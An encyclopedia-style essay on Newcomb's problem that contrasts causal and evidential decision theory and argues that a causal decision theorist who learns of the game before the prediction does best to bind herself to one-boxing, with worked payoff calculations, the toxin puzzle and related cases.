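# Committing to one box before the prediction: how a causal decision theorist can come to one-box in Newcomb's problem

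## Newcomb's problem and the causal rule of choice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given her beliefs and desires. A very reliable predictor guesses whether an agent will take one box or two, and uses the guess to decide whether to put a large sum in one of the boxes. The agent then makes her choice. The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 in the essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Philosophers reacted so strongly that the response became known as "Newcombmania", a name that Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) traces to the Journal of Philosophy.

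Philosophers care about the puzzle because it separates two accounts of rational choice that agree in almost every other case. According to causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act whose expected effects are best, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. According to evidential decision theory, she should choose the act that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expectation of good outcomes. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist takes both boxes and an evidential decision theorist takes one. But before the prediction is made, a causal decision theorist can have good reason to make sure that she will take only one.

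### The boxes and the predictor

Nozick restated the problem in 1974, replying to readers' letters in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner's column in Scientific American. One box contains $1,000 (K). The other contains either $1,000,000 (M) or nothing. The agent can either take only the second box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). In the version that most philosophers now use, the K box is transparent and the other is opaque.

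The predictor acts before the agent chooses. Nozick suggests imagining him as a graduate student from another planet who tests a theory of human psychology by measuring the state of people's brains. If he predicts that the agent will take only the opaque box, he puts M in it. If he predicts that she will take both boxes, or let a coin toss or some other random event decide, he leaves it empty. The agent knows these rules, and the predictor knows that she does. Nozick never says how accurate the predictor is, only that the agent has "enormous confidence" in him, based on a long run of correct predictions about her and about other people in the same situation.

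There are four possible results:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing, so the opaque box holds M | Predictor expected two-boxing, so the opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The calculations below assume that the agent wants only money and that each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last. Without the second assumption, the figures change but the disagreement remains.

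### Evidential and causal expected utility

Both camps hold that a rational agent maximises expected utility, which means she averages the values of each act's possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and picks the act with the highest average. They disagree about which probabilities to use.

Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the standard statement of the evidential rule. Let A be an act, let S₁, S₂ and so on be the states the world might be in, and let u be the value of an outcome. Evidential expected utility, V, is then

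V(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) · u(A & Sᵢ)

The weight P(Sᵢ | A) is a conditional probability: how likely the state is, on the supposition that the agent does A. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. If the agent one-boxes, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full; if she two-boxes, it is 1% likely to be full. So

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

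By the evidential rule she should take one box, by a wide margin, and she should do so even if the predictor were far less reliable. If he is right with probability p, one-boxing has the higher V whenever pM is greater than (1 − p)(M + K) + pK. That simplifies to p > ½ + K/2M, so with these sums p need only exceed 0.5005. Many of the readers who wrote to Scientific American worked out this figure themselves and thought it settled the matter. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) gives the same threshold in a more general form, in which one-boxing has the higher V if M is more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing by more than 0.001.

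The causal rule uses a different weight. Robert Stalnaker proposed it in a letter to Lewis in 1972, and Gibbard and Harper, in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978, reprinted in 1981), worked it out in print. Their starting point is that someone who weighs a major decision should ask, of each act, what would happen if she performed it. Write A □→ S for "if the agent were to do A, S would obtain". Causal expected utility, U, is

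U(A) = Σᵢ P(A □→ Sᵢ) · u(A & Sᵢ)

In Newcomb's problem the prediction is over by the time the agent acts, and her act does not cause it. If the opaque box is full, it would be full whether she took one box or two, and likewise if it is empty. The probability that it would be full if she one-boxed is therefore the same as the probability that it would be full if she two-boxed, and both are simply the probability that it is full. Call that x. Then

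U(one box) = xM = $1,000,000x

U(two boxes) = x(M + K) + (1 − x)K = $1,000,000x + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by exactly $1,000, whatever x is.

This calculation takes account of the predictor's track record, because the record affects x. An agent who is nearly certain that she will take both boxes should also be nearly certain that the opaque box is empty. With a 99% predictor, her x is about 0.01, so one-boxing is worth roughly $10,000 to her and two-boxing roughly $11,000. For an agent who is nearly certain that she will take one box, x is about 0.99, and the figures are roughly $990,000 and $991,000. The second agent should expect far more money, but each of them gains K by taking the transparent box as well. The same is true when the predictor is certain to be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Howard Sobel argued that even then an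 agent who one-boxes would have done better by taking both.

Lewis formulates the causal rule differently. The agent considers each hypothesis about how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts. She works out how good an act would be if each hypothesis were true, then averages these values, weighted by the hypotheses' unconditional probabilities. The result in Newcomb's problem is the same. Lewis's version makes explicit that the hypotheses are about what depends on the agent's acts at a particular time, so something that does not depend on what she does on Tuesday may well have depended on what she did on Monday.

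Gibbard and Harper say that V measures how welcome the news of an act would be, while U measures how effective the act is in bringing about what the agent wants. Learning that she is about to one-box would be very good news for the agent, because it would be strong evidence that M is in the box, but one-boxing does not cause M to be there. Lewis calls the evidential policy an irrational policy of "managing the news".

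### The dominance argument

The case for two-boxing does not need expected utility. One act dominates another if it has a better result in every possible state, and the table shows that two-boxing dominates one-boxing. If the opaque box is full, the agent gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. If it is empty, she gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one. She does not need to know which column she is in. *Preface to this edition* (2016) explains that Nozick presented the problem as a conflict between the dominance principle and Jeffrey's version of expected utility.

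*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives a vivid version of the argument. Suppose the agent has a friend who helped prepare the boxes, knows what is inside, and will signal which choice would be better for her. The friend will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent can therefore follow the advice without looking at the signal, and, the argument goes, she should take both boxes even if she has no such friend.

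Dominance reasoning, however, is sound only if the states in the columns are independent of the acts in the rows. Suppose a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she shouldn't study. Her mistake is to treat passing and failing as independent of studying. In the textbook's example, she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't, and studying is the better choice once the calculation includes those chances.

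Many of Gardner's correspondents held that dominance reasoning requires the states to be probabilistically independent of the acts, meaning that each state has the same probability whichever act the agent performs. Newcomb's problem doesn't meet this condition, because the box is much more likely to be full given that the agent one-boxes. If this is the right condition, the dominance argument fails. Nozick had already described this position and rejected it in his 1969 essay.

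Nozick's reason was a case in which a man knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful disease caused by a dominant gene. Both his copies of the gene were harmful, so any child of his will die of the disease too. T did not carry the gene. People who inherit the gene also tend to behave like scholars. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and would somewhat prefer the academic life however long he lives. But he reasons that choosing graduate school would be evidence that S is his father and that he will die young, so he chooses baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The states are not probabilistically independent of the acts, but the man's choice of career has no effect on who his father is. Nozick concludes that the dominance principle requires that the acts do not *influence* the states, and that it does not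 matter whether they change the agent's estimate of which state obtains.

Under that condition, the student's argument fails because studying helps to cause passing, and the argument for taking two boxes succeeds because the agent's choice does not affect what is in the box. The condition also means that a causal decision theorist will not accept "he predicted correctly" and "he predicted incorrectly" as states, since the prediction has already been made and the agent's choice makes it correct or incorrect. If the table used those columns, neither act would dominate. Two-boxing would pay $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second, while one-boxing would pay $1,000,000 and $0.

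Nozick did not think the father case was conclusive, because whatever makes Newcomb's problem harder than the clear case might also be a reason to decide it differently. One-boxers think it is such a reason. They can point out that previous players who took one box nearly always left with M, while those who took both nearly always left with K. If the agent wants only money, it seems odd to join the second group on purpose, which is why two-boxers face the familiar complaint that they end up poor. Evidentialists also have a theoretical advantage, since conditional probability is much better understood than causal influence.

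The evidential rule has an awkward consequence, however. In the textbook's version of the problem, which uses pounds but otherwise the same sums, the predictor threatens to show the agent what is in the opaque box unless she pays him £100,000. An agent who follows the evidential rule pays to avoid learning something that bears directly on her choice. She does so because she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and an agent who is going to take both boxes should expect the opaque one to be empty.

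### How philosophers divide

After more than fifty years, philosophers have not reached a consensus on Newcomb's problem. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports on the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which covered around 2,000 philosophers and 100 questions. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* show that, of the 1,071 people who answered the question on Newcomb's problem, 39.03% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.19% favoured one box, and 30.81% gave some other response. The figures add up to slightly over 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer. Another 714 people skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

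Specialists are much less evenly split. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reports that 73% of decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. The group had only 48 people, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the gap is large. The writer of the post disagrees with the majority and calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong".

Scientific American's readers leaned the other way. Of the first 148 who wrote in, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. The other 22 proposed ways to cheat, or thought that the conditions were impossible or that no such predictor could exist. The letter writers were not a random sample. One of them, Robert Heppe, argued for one box on the ground that the situation "is isomorphic with one in which the human moves first and openly". A causal decision theorist would deny that the two situations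 are alike, but she would take one box in Heppe's. If the agent chose first, in full view, and the predictor then filled the box accordingly, taking one box would cause M to be there.

Other readers said that their choice would depend on when the predictor made his prediction. If he had made it before they considered the problem, they would take both boxes, since their thinking could not affect it. If he was going to make it after they had started thinking, they would try hard to settle on one box so that he could base his prediction on that. Some hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both, but Nozick remarks that this underestimates the predictor. In the standard problem, the agent cannot influence the prediction because it has already been made when she chooses. What changes for someone who follows the causal rule if she learns of the game before the predictor has studied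 her?

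## What it means to bind oneself

An agent who hears of the game early enough can try to settle in advance which boxes she will take. Decision theorists say she binds herself if she does something now that fixes her later choice. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe an agent who can irrevocably commit herself to a plan, after which "she will be unable to reconsider, and so will have no future decisions".

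Binding oneself can help even when there is no predictor. In one example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in a finite time. Eve may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) gives the first piece a value of ½ to Eve, the second ¼ and so on, and expulsion a value of −10. A single piece never makes the difference between taking finitely many and taking infinitely many, so whatever she does about the others, she does better to take the one in front of her. If she is sure that taking it will not affect her later choices, causal decision theory requires her to take it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when refusing them all would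 have left her at 0. If she could bind herself at the start to take the first million pieces and then stop, she would eat nearly the whole apple and stay in the Garden.

The best-known case of binding is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to distort what he wanted. Binding would also help Eve, even though her desires stay the same throughout and she makes no mistake at any step. Arntzenius and colleagues do not consider the inability to bind oneself a failure of rationality, and they infer that Eve's loss does not count against decision theory. Meacham rejects that inference. The agent in Newcomb's problem is more like Eve than Ulysses, since she wants money both before and after the prediction.

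Influencing one's later choices by what one does now is ordinary, and binding is the extreme case of it. Eve needs the extreme case because even a one-in-ten-million chance of slipping at each piece, independently of the others, would make her certain to take infinitely many. Newcomb's problem has only one later choice, so a very small risk of slipping should matter much less.

### Extra acts or extra willpower

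Meacham points out that the ability to bind oneself could mean two things. It could mean having extra acts available, each of which leads directly to the outcome some plan would have produced. Or it could mean having the willpower to carry out whatever one plans, with no extra acts.

Meacham spells out the first reading using decision trees. A decision problem consists of the agent's beliefs, her desires and the acts open to her at a given moment. A decision tree links such problems together, because what she does at one point affects which problems she faces next. A comprehensive strategy picks one available act for every decision problem. We form what he calls the "binding closure" of a tree by adding to each decision point one binding act for every comprehensive strategy. Each binding act has the same outcome, in the respects that matter, as following the corresponding strategy from that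 point on, so the agent can in effect skip to the end of the tree. Being able to bind oneself in the first sense means being in a tree of this kind.

Suppose an agent learns about Newcomb's game on Monday, the predictor studies her on Tuesday, and she faces the boxes on Wednesday. In the original tree, she has nothing to decide on Monday. The binding closure lets her bind herself that day to take one box, which leads wherever a strategy of one-boxing would have led in the original tree. With a good predictor, that is very probably $1,000,000. She can also bind herself on Wednesday, but by then it is useless because it has the same outcome as taking one box, and taking both would get her $1,000 more.

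A comprehensive strategy covers every choice an agent could face, which is far more than she needs. Meacham therefore also allows partial strategies, which cover only some decision problems. Binding herself to a partial strategy removes the branches that conflict with it and leaves the rest of the tree unchanged. This is the natural model for Newcomb's problem, where the agent wants to fix her choice about the boxes and leave her other choices open.

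Meacham argues that only the first kind of binding can help an agent who always follows decision theory. Suppose she has the willpower to carry out any plan. If her plan agrees with the theory at every step, she would have done the same things without the willpower. If the plan conflicts with the theory at some step, carrying it out means violating the theory, which by hypothesis she never does. So the willpower gains her nothing. A causal decision theorist can plan on Monday to one-box, but on Wednesday two-boxing pays $1,000 more, and if she sticks to the plan she no longer always follows causal decision theory. A binding act is different because she performs it on Monday and can judge it then by its effects.

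This argument is valid, but it depends on a strict description of the agent. It doesn't show that willpower would leave anyone poor. A person with enough of it could take one box on Wednesday and go home with the million; she just wouldn't be following the causal rule at that moment. (Defenders of resoluteness, whose arguments Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, surveys, think that she might still be rational.)

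The two readings can also be hard to tell apart. Meacham notes that someone might model an iron will as an act that leads directly to the plan's outcome, which would put it under the first reading. Arntzenius and colleagues count the ability to form a plan and make oneself into someone who will follow it unreflectively as an example of binding. Although this resembles willpower, the later self doesn't weigh her options, so she makes no decision that could violate the theory. Which reading applies depends on whether the agent still has a choice to make when she reaches the boxes.

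### Predicting and intending

Being sure of what one will do is not binding. Eve can foresee all of her choices, and this does nothing to save her.

An agent binds herself only if she does something that causes her to one-box. Growing more confident that she will one-box can be good news, but it isn't enough. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine replacing Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece of apple. Adviser 37 thinks the others are like him, so if he refuses his piece, he becomes more confident that they are refusing theirs. But he doesn't make them refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, do not count his extra confidence as a reason to refuse. Likewise, an agent who notices on Monday that she has the habits of a typical one-boxer has learned something encouraging, but noticing it doesn't bind her.

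Intentions are closer to binding, since intending to do something usually makes a person more likely to do it. Arntzenius and colleagues describe Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on each of an infinite series of occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time. He cannot bind himself, but he may be able to form an intention to always say "1", and they think he would be irrational not to form it if he can.

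The intention helps Fred because he never has a reason to depart from it. Eve, by contrast, can announce that she will stop after a million pieces, but when Satan offers her the next one, she will still do better by taking it. A Newcomb player who merely intends to one-box is in Eve's position. She knows on Monday that she will have a $1,000 reason to change her mind on Wednesday, so it is unclear whether she can even form the intention.

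### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) presents a case that isolates this question. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you intend at midnight to drink it the following afternoon, he will reward you with a million dollars in the morning. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money. If you qualify, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink, and you are free to change your mind once you have it.

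You can't get the million by planning to form the intention, collect the money and leave the toxin alone. If that is your plan at midnight, you don't intend to drink, and the scanner will show that you don't. You would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars, but there is a problem with planning to drink it too. By tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking won't change that. You can see now that you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to.

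Kavka's explanation is that intentions are dispositions to act, which people base on reasons for acting. If an intention were a command that you gave yourself, you could simply issue it at midnight. The million dollars gives you a reason to *intend* to drink, but not a reason to *drink*, and he thinks that reasons for drinking constrain what you can intend in much the way that evidence constrains what you can believe. He says that you either cannot form the intention or would find it extremely difficult. Someone who didn't think about tomorrow afternoon might manage it. The difficulty arises for an agent who sees clearly that she will have no reason to drink, as the agents of decision theory usually do.

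Goldstein (2003), in *Examining boxing and toxin*, finds the same torment in Newcomb's problem. The player wants a one-boxer's temperament, so that the opaque box is likely to be full, and then wants her temperament to change so that she takes both boxes. She can't plan this change, because planning it would mean she already had a two-boxer's temperament.

The Newcomb player faces a harder problem, though. The billionaire pays anyone who sincerely intends to drink, even if they later change their mind, whereas the predictor is trying to foresee an act. If he is as good as the story supposes, he will usually foresee when an agent will abandon a sincere intention. So even if she could form the intention on demand, she would still need a way to make it last until Wednesday.

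Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that causal decision theory can justify both drinking the toxin and one-boxing if it models how the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause her actions. On the more usual view, which Kavka shares, the causal rule leaves her without a reason to do either when the time comes, so she needs to arrange something outside her own deliberation.

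In Kavka's toxin puzzle, you become rich if you intend to drink a toxin that would make you ill for a day. Your son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests binding yourself to drink it. You could promise someone who would never release you, sign an agreement to give everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't drink, or hire a hitman to kill you if you don't. The contract forbids all such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the relevant facts. Kavka has to forbid them because any of them would solve the puzzle. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem doesn't forbid them.

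### Removing an option and penalising it

Andreou describes precommitment devices as either making it impossible to depart from a course of action or attaching a severe penalty to doing so. The two kinds work quite differently in Newcomb's problem.

An agent can bind herself in the strict sense by making two-boxing impossible. For example, she could arrange on Monday for someone to carry off the transparent box as soon as she enters the room on Wednesday. She will then take the opaque box because nothing else is left.

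To make two-boxing costly, she could sign a contract under which she pays a penalty, F, if she takes both boxes. She can still take both on Wednesday, and she will decide by the causal rule as usual. Let x again be her probability that the opaque box is full. Then

U(one box) = xM

U(two boxes) = x(M + K − F) + (1 − x)(K − F) = xM + K − F

One-boxing is better by F − K, whatever x is. So if F is more than $1,000, a causal decision theorist takes one box by her own reckoning on the day, even though her choice has no effect on what is in it. With a penalty of $1,500, the results are:

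| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes and pay the penalty | $999,500 | −$500 |

Taking one box now dominates taking two, since it leaves her $500 better off in either column. And because she takes one box, she never pays the penalty.

A penalty that is too small leaves her worse off than no penalty. If F is $600, two-boxing is still better by $400, so she takes both boxes. A good predictor will have expected this and left the opaque box empty, so she ends up with $400 after paying the penalty, instead of $1,000. She must also believe the contract will be enforced. If she thinks there is only an even chance of that, F has to exceed $2,000. If she can buy her way out for $200, two-boxing will cost her at most $200, however large the penalty in the contract.

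In the same calculation, F for a promise is the amount of money she would give up rather than break her word, which can be large if she is conscientious. This explains why Kavka specifies a promise to someone who will not release you. A promise to oneself is usually worthless because one can release oneself at will, although Kavka says it would help the unusual person who takes pride in never doing so.

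The penalty has to fall on two-boxing itself. If the player instead makes a side bet on whether the predictor was right, what she should do depends on what she already believes about the prediction. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses a game in which such a bet pays $25 if the prediction was accurate and loses $75 if it was not. A player who is confident that the predictor expected her to one-box can expect $125 from one-boxing and $25 from two-boxing. If she is confident that he expected her to two-box, she can expect to lose $75 by one-boxing and to gain $25 by two-boxing.

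The same thing happens with the sums used here, where the bet pays $2,500 if the prediction was right and costs $7,500 if it was wrong. One-boxing has the higher U only if x is above 0.55, so someone who expects to two-box, and therefore thinks the opaque box is probably empty, will go on expecting to two-box. A flat penalty of more than $1,000 for two-boxing would lead her to one-box whatever she thought was in the opaque box.

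### Does the bound agent choose one box?

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that an ideally rational agent who knew about the game before the prediction would bind herself to one-box. But he denies that she would later *decide* to one-box. Binding turns her future self into an "automaton" that carries out the earlier plan without consulting her information or goals at that point. He thinks no agent can rationally decide to one-box, though a rational agent may end up one-boxing.

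This is plainly right about the agent who has had the transparent box carried off. She made her decision on Monday. It also seems right about someone who has trained herself to follow the plan unreflectively, though she still has both boxes within reach. If we stopped her and asked, she might well say that taking both would be better. Andreou treats preferences as comparative evaluations, and says that a person's behaviour may not reveal them, for instance when the person follows a prior plan without deliberating.

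The agent who faces a penalty still makes a decision. She is free to take both boxes, compares $1,000 with F, and leaves the transparent box where it is. She could also change her mind for good reason. If someone raised the money in the transparent box to $5,000 on Wednesday morning, a $1,500 penalty would no longer deter her from taking both, whereas the agent whose transparent box has gone would still leave with only the opaque one.

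Schwarz is talking about binding in the strict sense, where no later decision remains, so this doesn't refute him, but it does mean that his description doesn't fit every way of committing oneself in advance. The penalised agent still decides to take one box, and her decision is rational by the causal rule, but only because two-boxing no longer pays her more. Taking the transparent box always adds $1,000 in Nozick's version of Newcomb's problem, whereas it leaves her F − $1,000 worse off, so on Wednesday she no longer faces the choice over which causal and evidential decision theorists disagree.

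## The argument for binding before the prediction

An agent who signs a penalty contract on Monday, or has someone carry the transparent box away, will not take that box on Wednesday. Either arrangement costs her the $1,000 she would otherwise have taken, so a causal decision theorist will bind herself only if doing so brings about something worth more.

### The premises

The argument that it does has four premises:

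1. The agent knows on Monday that the predictor will examine her on Tuesday and that she will face the boxes on Wednesday.
2. She can bind herself on Monday to take only the opaque box.
3. The predictor is more likely to predict one-boxing if she binds herself than if she doesn't.
4. She foresees that she will take both boxes if she doesn't bind herself.

If the difference in premise 3 is large enough, she does best by the causal rule to bind herself.

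She can accept premise 4 without thinking she is weak-willed, because she follows the causal rule, expects to go on following it, and can work out on Monday which act it will favour on Wednesday. The argument needs the premise because binding would gain nothing for someone who was sure to one-box anyway. Someone who follows the evidential rule, for instance, would already look like a one-boxer to the predictor.

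The usual story about the predictor makes Premise 3 plausible. He is good at foreseeing what people will do, and someone who has settled her later choice should be at least as easy to predict as someone who has yet to deliberate.

### What binding is worth

Let q_b be the probability that the predictor would expect one-boxing if she bound herself, and q_u the probability that he would expect it if she did not. If she binds herself, she gets M when he expects one-boxing and nothing otherwise. If she doesn't, she takes both boxes, so she gets K in any case and M as well if he wrongly expected her to take one. So

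U(bind) = q_b · M

U(don't bind) = q_u(M + K) + (1 − q_u)K = q_u · M + K

Binding is better when q_b · M is greater than q_u · M + K, which simplifies to

q_b − q_u > K/M = 0.001

Binding therefore only has to raise the chance of a one-box prediction by more than a tenth of a percentage point, and with a good predictor it raises it by far more. If q_b is 0.99 and q_u is 0.01, binding has an expected value of $990,000 and not binding has an expected value of $11,000. The gain of $979,000 is the $980,000 increase in the expected contents of the opaque box minus the $1,000 she gives up in the transparent one.

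The gain is also the most she would pay for a binding device. If a lawyer wanted $500,000 to draw up an unbreakable contract, she should sign. (She would be taking a risk, since there is a 1% chance that she pays the lawyer and then finds the opaque box empty. The calculation allows for that, given the assumption that each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last.)

The predictor need not be especially good. If he is right with the same probability p about people who bind themselves and people who don't, then q_b = p and q_u = 1 − p, and the gain is (2p − 1)M − K:

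| Predictor's accuracy | Gain from binding |
|---|---|
| 99% | $979,000 |
| 90% | $799,000 |
| 60% | $199,000 |
| 51% | $19,000 |
| 50% | −$1,000 |

If the predictor does no better than a coin toss, binding is a mistake, because the agent gives up the transparent box for nothing. Otherwise, the value of binding depends on the difference between q_b and q_u, so binding can be worthwhile even if the predictor is badly wrong about one group. Suppose he expects one-boxing from 95% of the people who bind themselves and from 90% of those who don't. He is wrong about nearly everyone in the unbound group, but binding is still worth $49,000.

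### Why the calculation is causal

These numbers may suggest that the causal decision theorist has slipped into evidential reasoning without noticing, because they match the evidential ones. With a 99% predictor, the evidential rule also favours one-boxing by $979,000, and its threshold of 0.5005 is the accuracy above which binding pays. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) uses a 90% predictor, which gives one-boxing an evidential value of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. The difference of $799,000 again equals the gain from binding.

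The figures match because both calculations make the opaque box 99% likely to be full in one row and 1% likely in the other, but they use those probabilities for different reasons. The evidential calculation concerns Wednesday's choice and uses the probability that the box is full *given that* she takes one. The binding calculation concerns Monday's choice and uses the probability that the predictor *would* expect one-boxing if she were to bind herself. In the notation of Gibbard and Harper's rule, q_b is P(bind □→ he predicts one-boxing). Binding herself changes something about her mind or her circumstances. On Tuesday the predictor finds out about that change, or about its effects on her, and this leads him to put the money in the box. Each step causes a later one, so she is still reasoning causally.

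The dominance argument doesn't count against binding, because binding influences the prediction. Given either prediction, she gets $1,000 more if she doesn't bind herself, just as she gets $1,000 more by two-boxing on Wednesday. But an agent who refused to bind herself for this reason would be making the same mistake as the student who doesn't study for her exam.

Estimating q_b from a correlation can give the wrong value. Suppose the predictor expects one-boxing from 99% of the people who buy binding devices, but most of them already had a one-boxer's temperament, and he would have expected it from them anyway. The device then affects his predictions much less than the 99% suggests. We could measure its effect by handing it out by coin toss, which is independent of temperament, and comparing his predictions for people with and without it. Causal decision theorists need the figures from such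 an experiment.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, treats decision theory as a whole in this way, comparing the decision theorist to a pharmaceutical scientist who varies one factor, controls for causally independent ones and observes the result. If we vary what people do at the boxes, everyone who takes both ends up $1,000 richer than if they had taken one. If we vary the decision theory they use, those whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get $1 million and the others tend to get $1,000. Greene regards both findings as causal. Binding is an act, like taking a box, but it happens early enough to affect the prediction, as the agent's decision theory does.

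People bind themselves for similar reasons when there is no predictor at all. In an example by the philosopher Edward McClennen, Row moves first and Column second, and the payoffs (Row's first) are:

| | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays No-D | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays D | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column gains a point by playing U, whatever Row does. Row expects this and plays D, so each of them gets 2. If Column could bind himself to No-U beforehand and let Row know, Row would play No-D and Column would get 3. He would still do better by binding himself if doing so reduced his payoff by 0.2. Similarly, a Newcomb player binds herself to change what the predictor does. But a private resolution may not convince Row, whereas Newcomb's predictor can detect it.

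### Who accepts the conclusion

People who disagree about whether to one-box in Newcomb's problem still accept the argument for early binding. Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, writes that the evidence "unequivocally supports two-boxing as the rational option". But he thinks an agent can influence the contents of the opaque box if the predictor has not yet studied her, and he advises her that "you need to commit yourself to one-boxing".

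Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, comes to the same conclusion, although he rejects causal decision theory and thinks one should take one box even after the prediction. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), he imagines that humans, surrounded by temptations, have evolved the ability to make resolutions that they cannot later reconsider. If a causal decision theorist resolves to one-box before the predictor examines him, he can expect his resolution to be a direct cause of the million being in the opaque box. Yudkowsky writes that "all decision theories agree" he should make this resolution, even if he later wishes he could take both boxes. He had already written in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008) that the point was "agreed even among causal decision theorists".

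Schwarz, a two-boxer like Burgess, calls it "uncontroversial" that someone who knows about the game before the prediction should commit herself if she can.

Yudkowsky and Schwarz assert this consensus without documenting it, but the derivation is short, and a causal decision theorist who accepts its premises has no obvious way to resist the conclusion. Still, "all decision theories agree" is a little too strong. The causal decision theorist has a strong reason to bind herself, but an evidential decision theorist who is certain that she will one-box, and that the predictor will see this, has nothing to gain by doing so. She wouldn't object to a free binding device, but she wouldn't pay a dollar for one.

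The argument may also explain part of one-boxing's appeal. When Schwarz taught the problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers were following the evidential rule. Many agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent, where the evidential rule favours taking both. They argued that committing to one-boxing would make it likely that the million was there. Schwarz finds this most convincing when the agent knows about the game before the prediction, and in that case the causal decision theorist agrees with them.

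### Chewing gum and Newcomb's Soda

Early binding is useless in some problems that otherwise look very like Newcomb's. In Yudkowsky's example, a medical study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. A second study then finds that most gum-chewers carry a gene, CGTA, and reports these death rates:

| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
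|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Doesn't have the gene | 8% | 11% |

(The two studies' figures are slightly inconsistent, since no mixture of 89% and 8% averages 90%, but only the pattern matters for the example.) Chewing gum protects people in both groups, because the saliva kills the bacteria that form abscesses. Gum-chewers die more often because the gene that makes people want to chew gum also makes them vulnerable to abscesses.

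Deciding to chew gum is bad news, just as deciding to take both boxes is. A causal decision theorist chews anyway, because chewing protects her whether or not she has the gene. Binding herself on Monday to give up gum wouldn't help her, since it can't change her genes and would only deprive her of that protection. If g is her probability of having the gene, binding raises her risk of death by 0.10g + 0.03(1 − g), which is between 3 and 10 percentage points whatever g is.

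In this case, q_b and q_u from the earlier inequality are equal. Binding doesn't change the important fact, and she still gives something up to do it. In Newcomb's problem, q_b and q_u can be 98 percentage points apart.

Because the gene has been there since birth, an evidential decision theorist might take even Monday's resolution to avoid gum as a hopeful sign about her genes. Newcomb's Soda, a second example of Yudkowsky's, removes this complication. Experimenters are about to give each subject one of two sodas at random. The Chocolate Soda produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drinks it will get $1,000,000. The Vanilla Soda produces an unconscious desire for vanilla and pays nothing. Each subject then chooses an ice cream, and anyone who eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose chocolate had drunk the Chocolate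 Soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the Vanilla Soda.

When the ice cream is in front of her, an evidential decision theorist chooses chocolate, because its V is $900,000 and vanilla's is $101,000. But suppose she can bind herself to a flavour before she gets the soda. Her commitment is no evidence about a random assignment that hasn't happened yet, so she has an even chance of the million whichever flavour she picks. Binding herself to vanilla is then worth $501,000 and binding herself to chocolate $500,000, so she should bind herself to vanilla, even though she would otherwise choose chocolate. A causal decision theorist doesn't need to bind herself, because she eats vanilla anyway.

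So both theories favour the same early commitments, to one box in Newcomb's problem and to vanilla in Newcomb's Soda. Yudkowsky infers that the two problems have different structures. He also posed them to four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box and chose vanilla, one of them after first saying chocolate, although the evidential rule favours one box and chocolate. Four friends and Schwarz's class are very weak evidence about how people in general reason, but they suggest that some one-boxers care more about what they would have wanted to commit to than about what their choice indicates.

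### Nozick's question

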